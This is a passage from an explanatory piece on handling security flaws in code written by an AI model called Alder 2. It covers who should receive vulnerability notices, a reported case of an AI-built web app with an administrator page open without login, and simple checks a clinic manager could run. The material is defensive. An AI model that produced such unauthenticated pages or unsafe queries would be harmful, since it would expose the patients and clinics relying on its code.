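#### Readers who cannot act

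The notice should go to the clinic and its software supplier, because they can act on it. A patient who books an appointment through the clinic's website can't inspect its code and probably doesn't know that Alder 2 wrote it, so sending the notice to patients would worry them without making them safer. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* describes a new European standard under which developers should notify the operators of AI systems and have plans for models that they can't easily update.

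A clinic manager who can't read code can still do a few checks. In one of CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 built a working web app with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. The manager could try to open the administrator's page on the clinic's website without logging in. This wouldn't reveal an unsafe database query, so the manager would still need to ask the supplier how the queries were checked and by whom.

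People who can act may also choose not to. Qin (2024), in *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, reports that people often fail to protect themselves against unlikely but severe weather even when protection is worth the cost. Companies that host Alder 2 could reduce this problem by checking for unsafe queries unless a customer opts out. But nobody could turn on this check for a downloaded copy inside a product whose maker has gone out of business. The only remedy would be to stop using the product, and its users might not know that it contains Alder 2.
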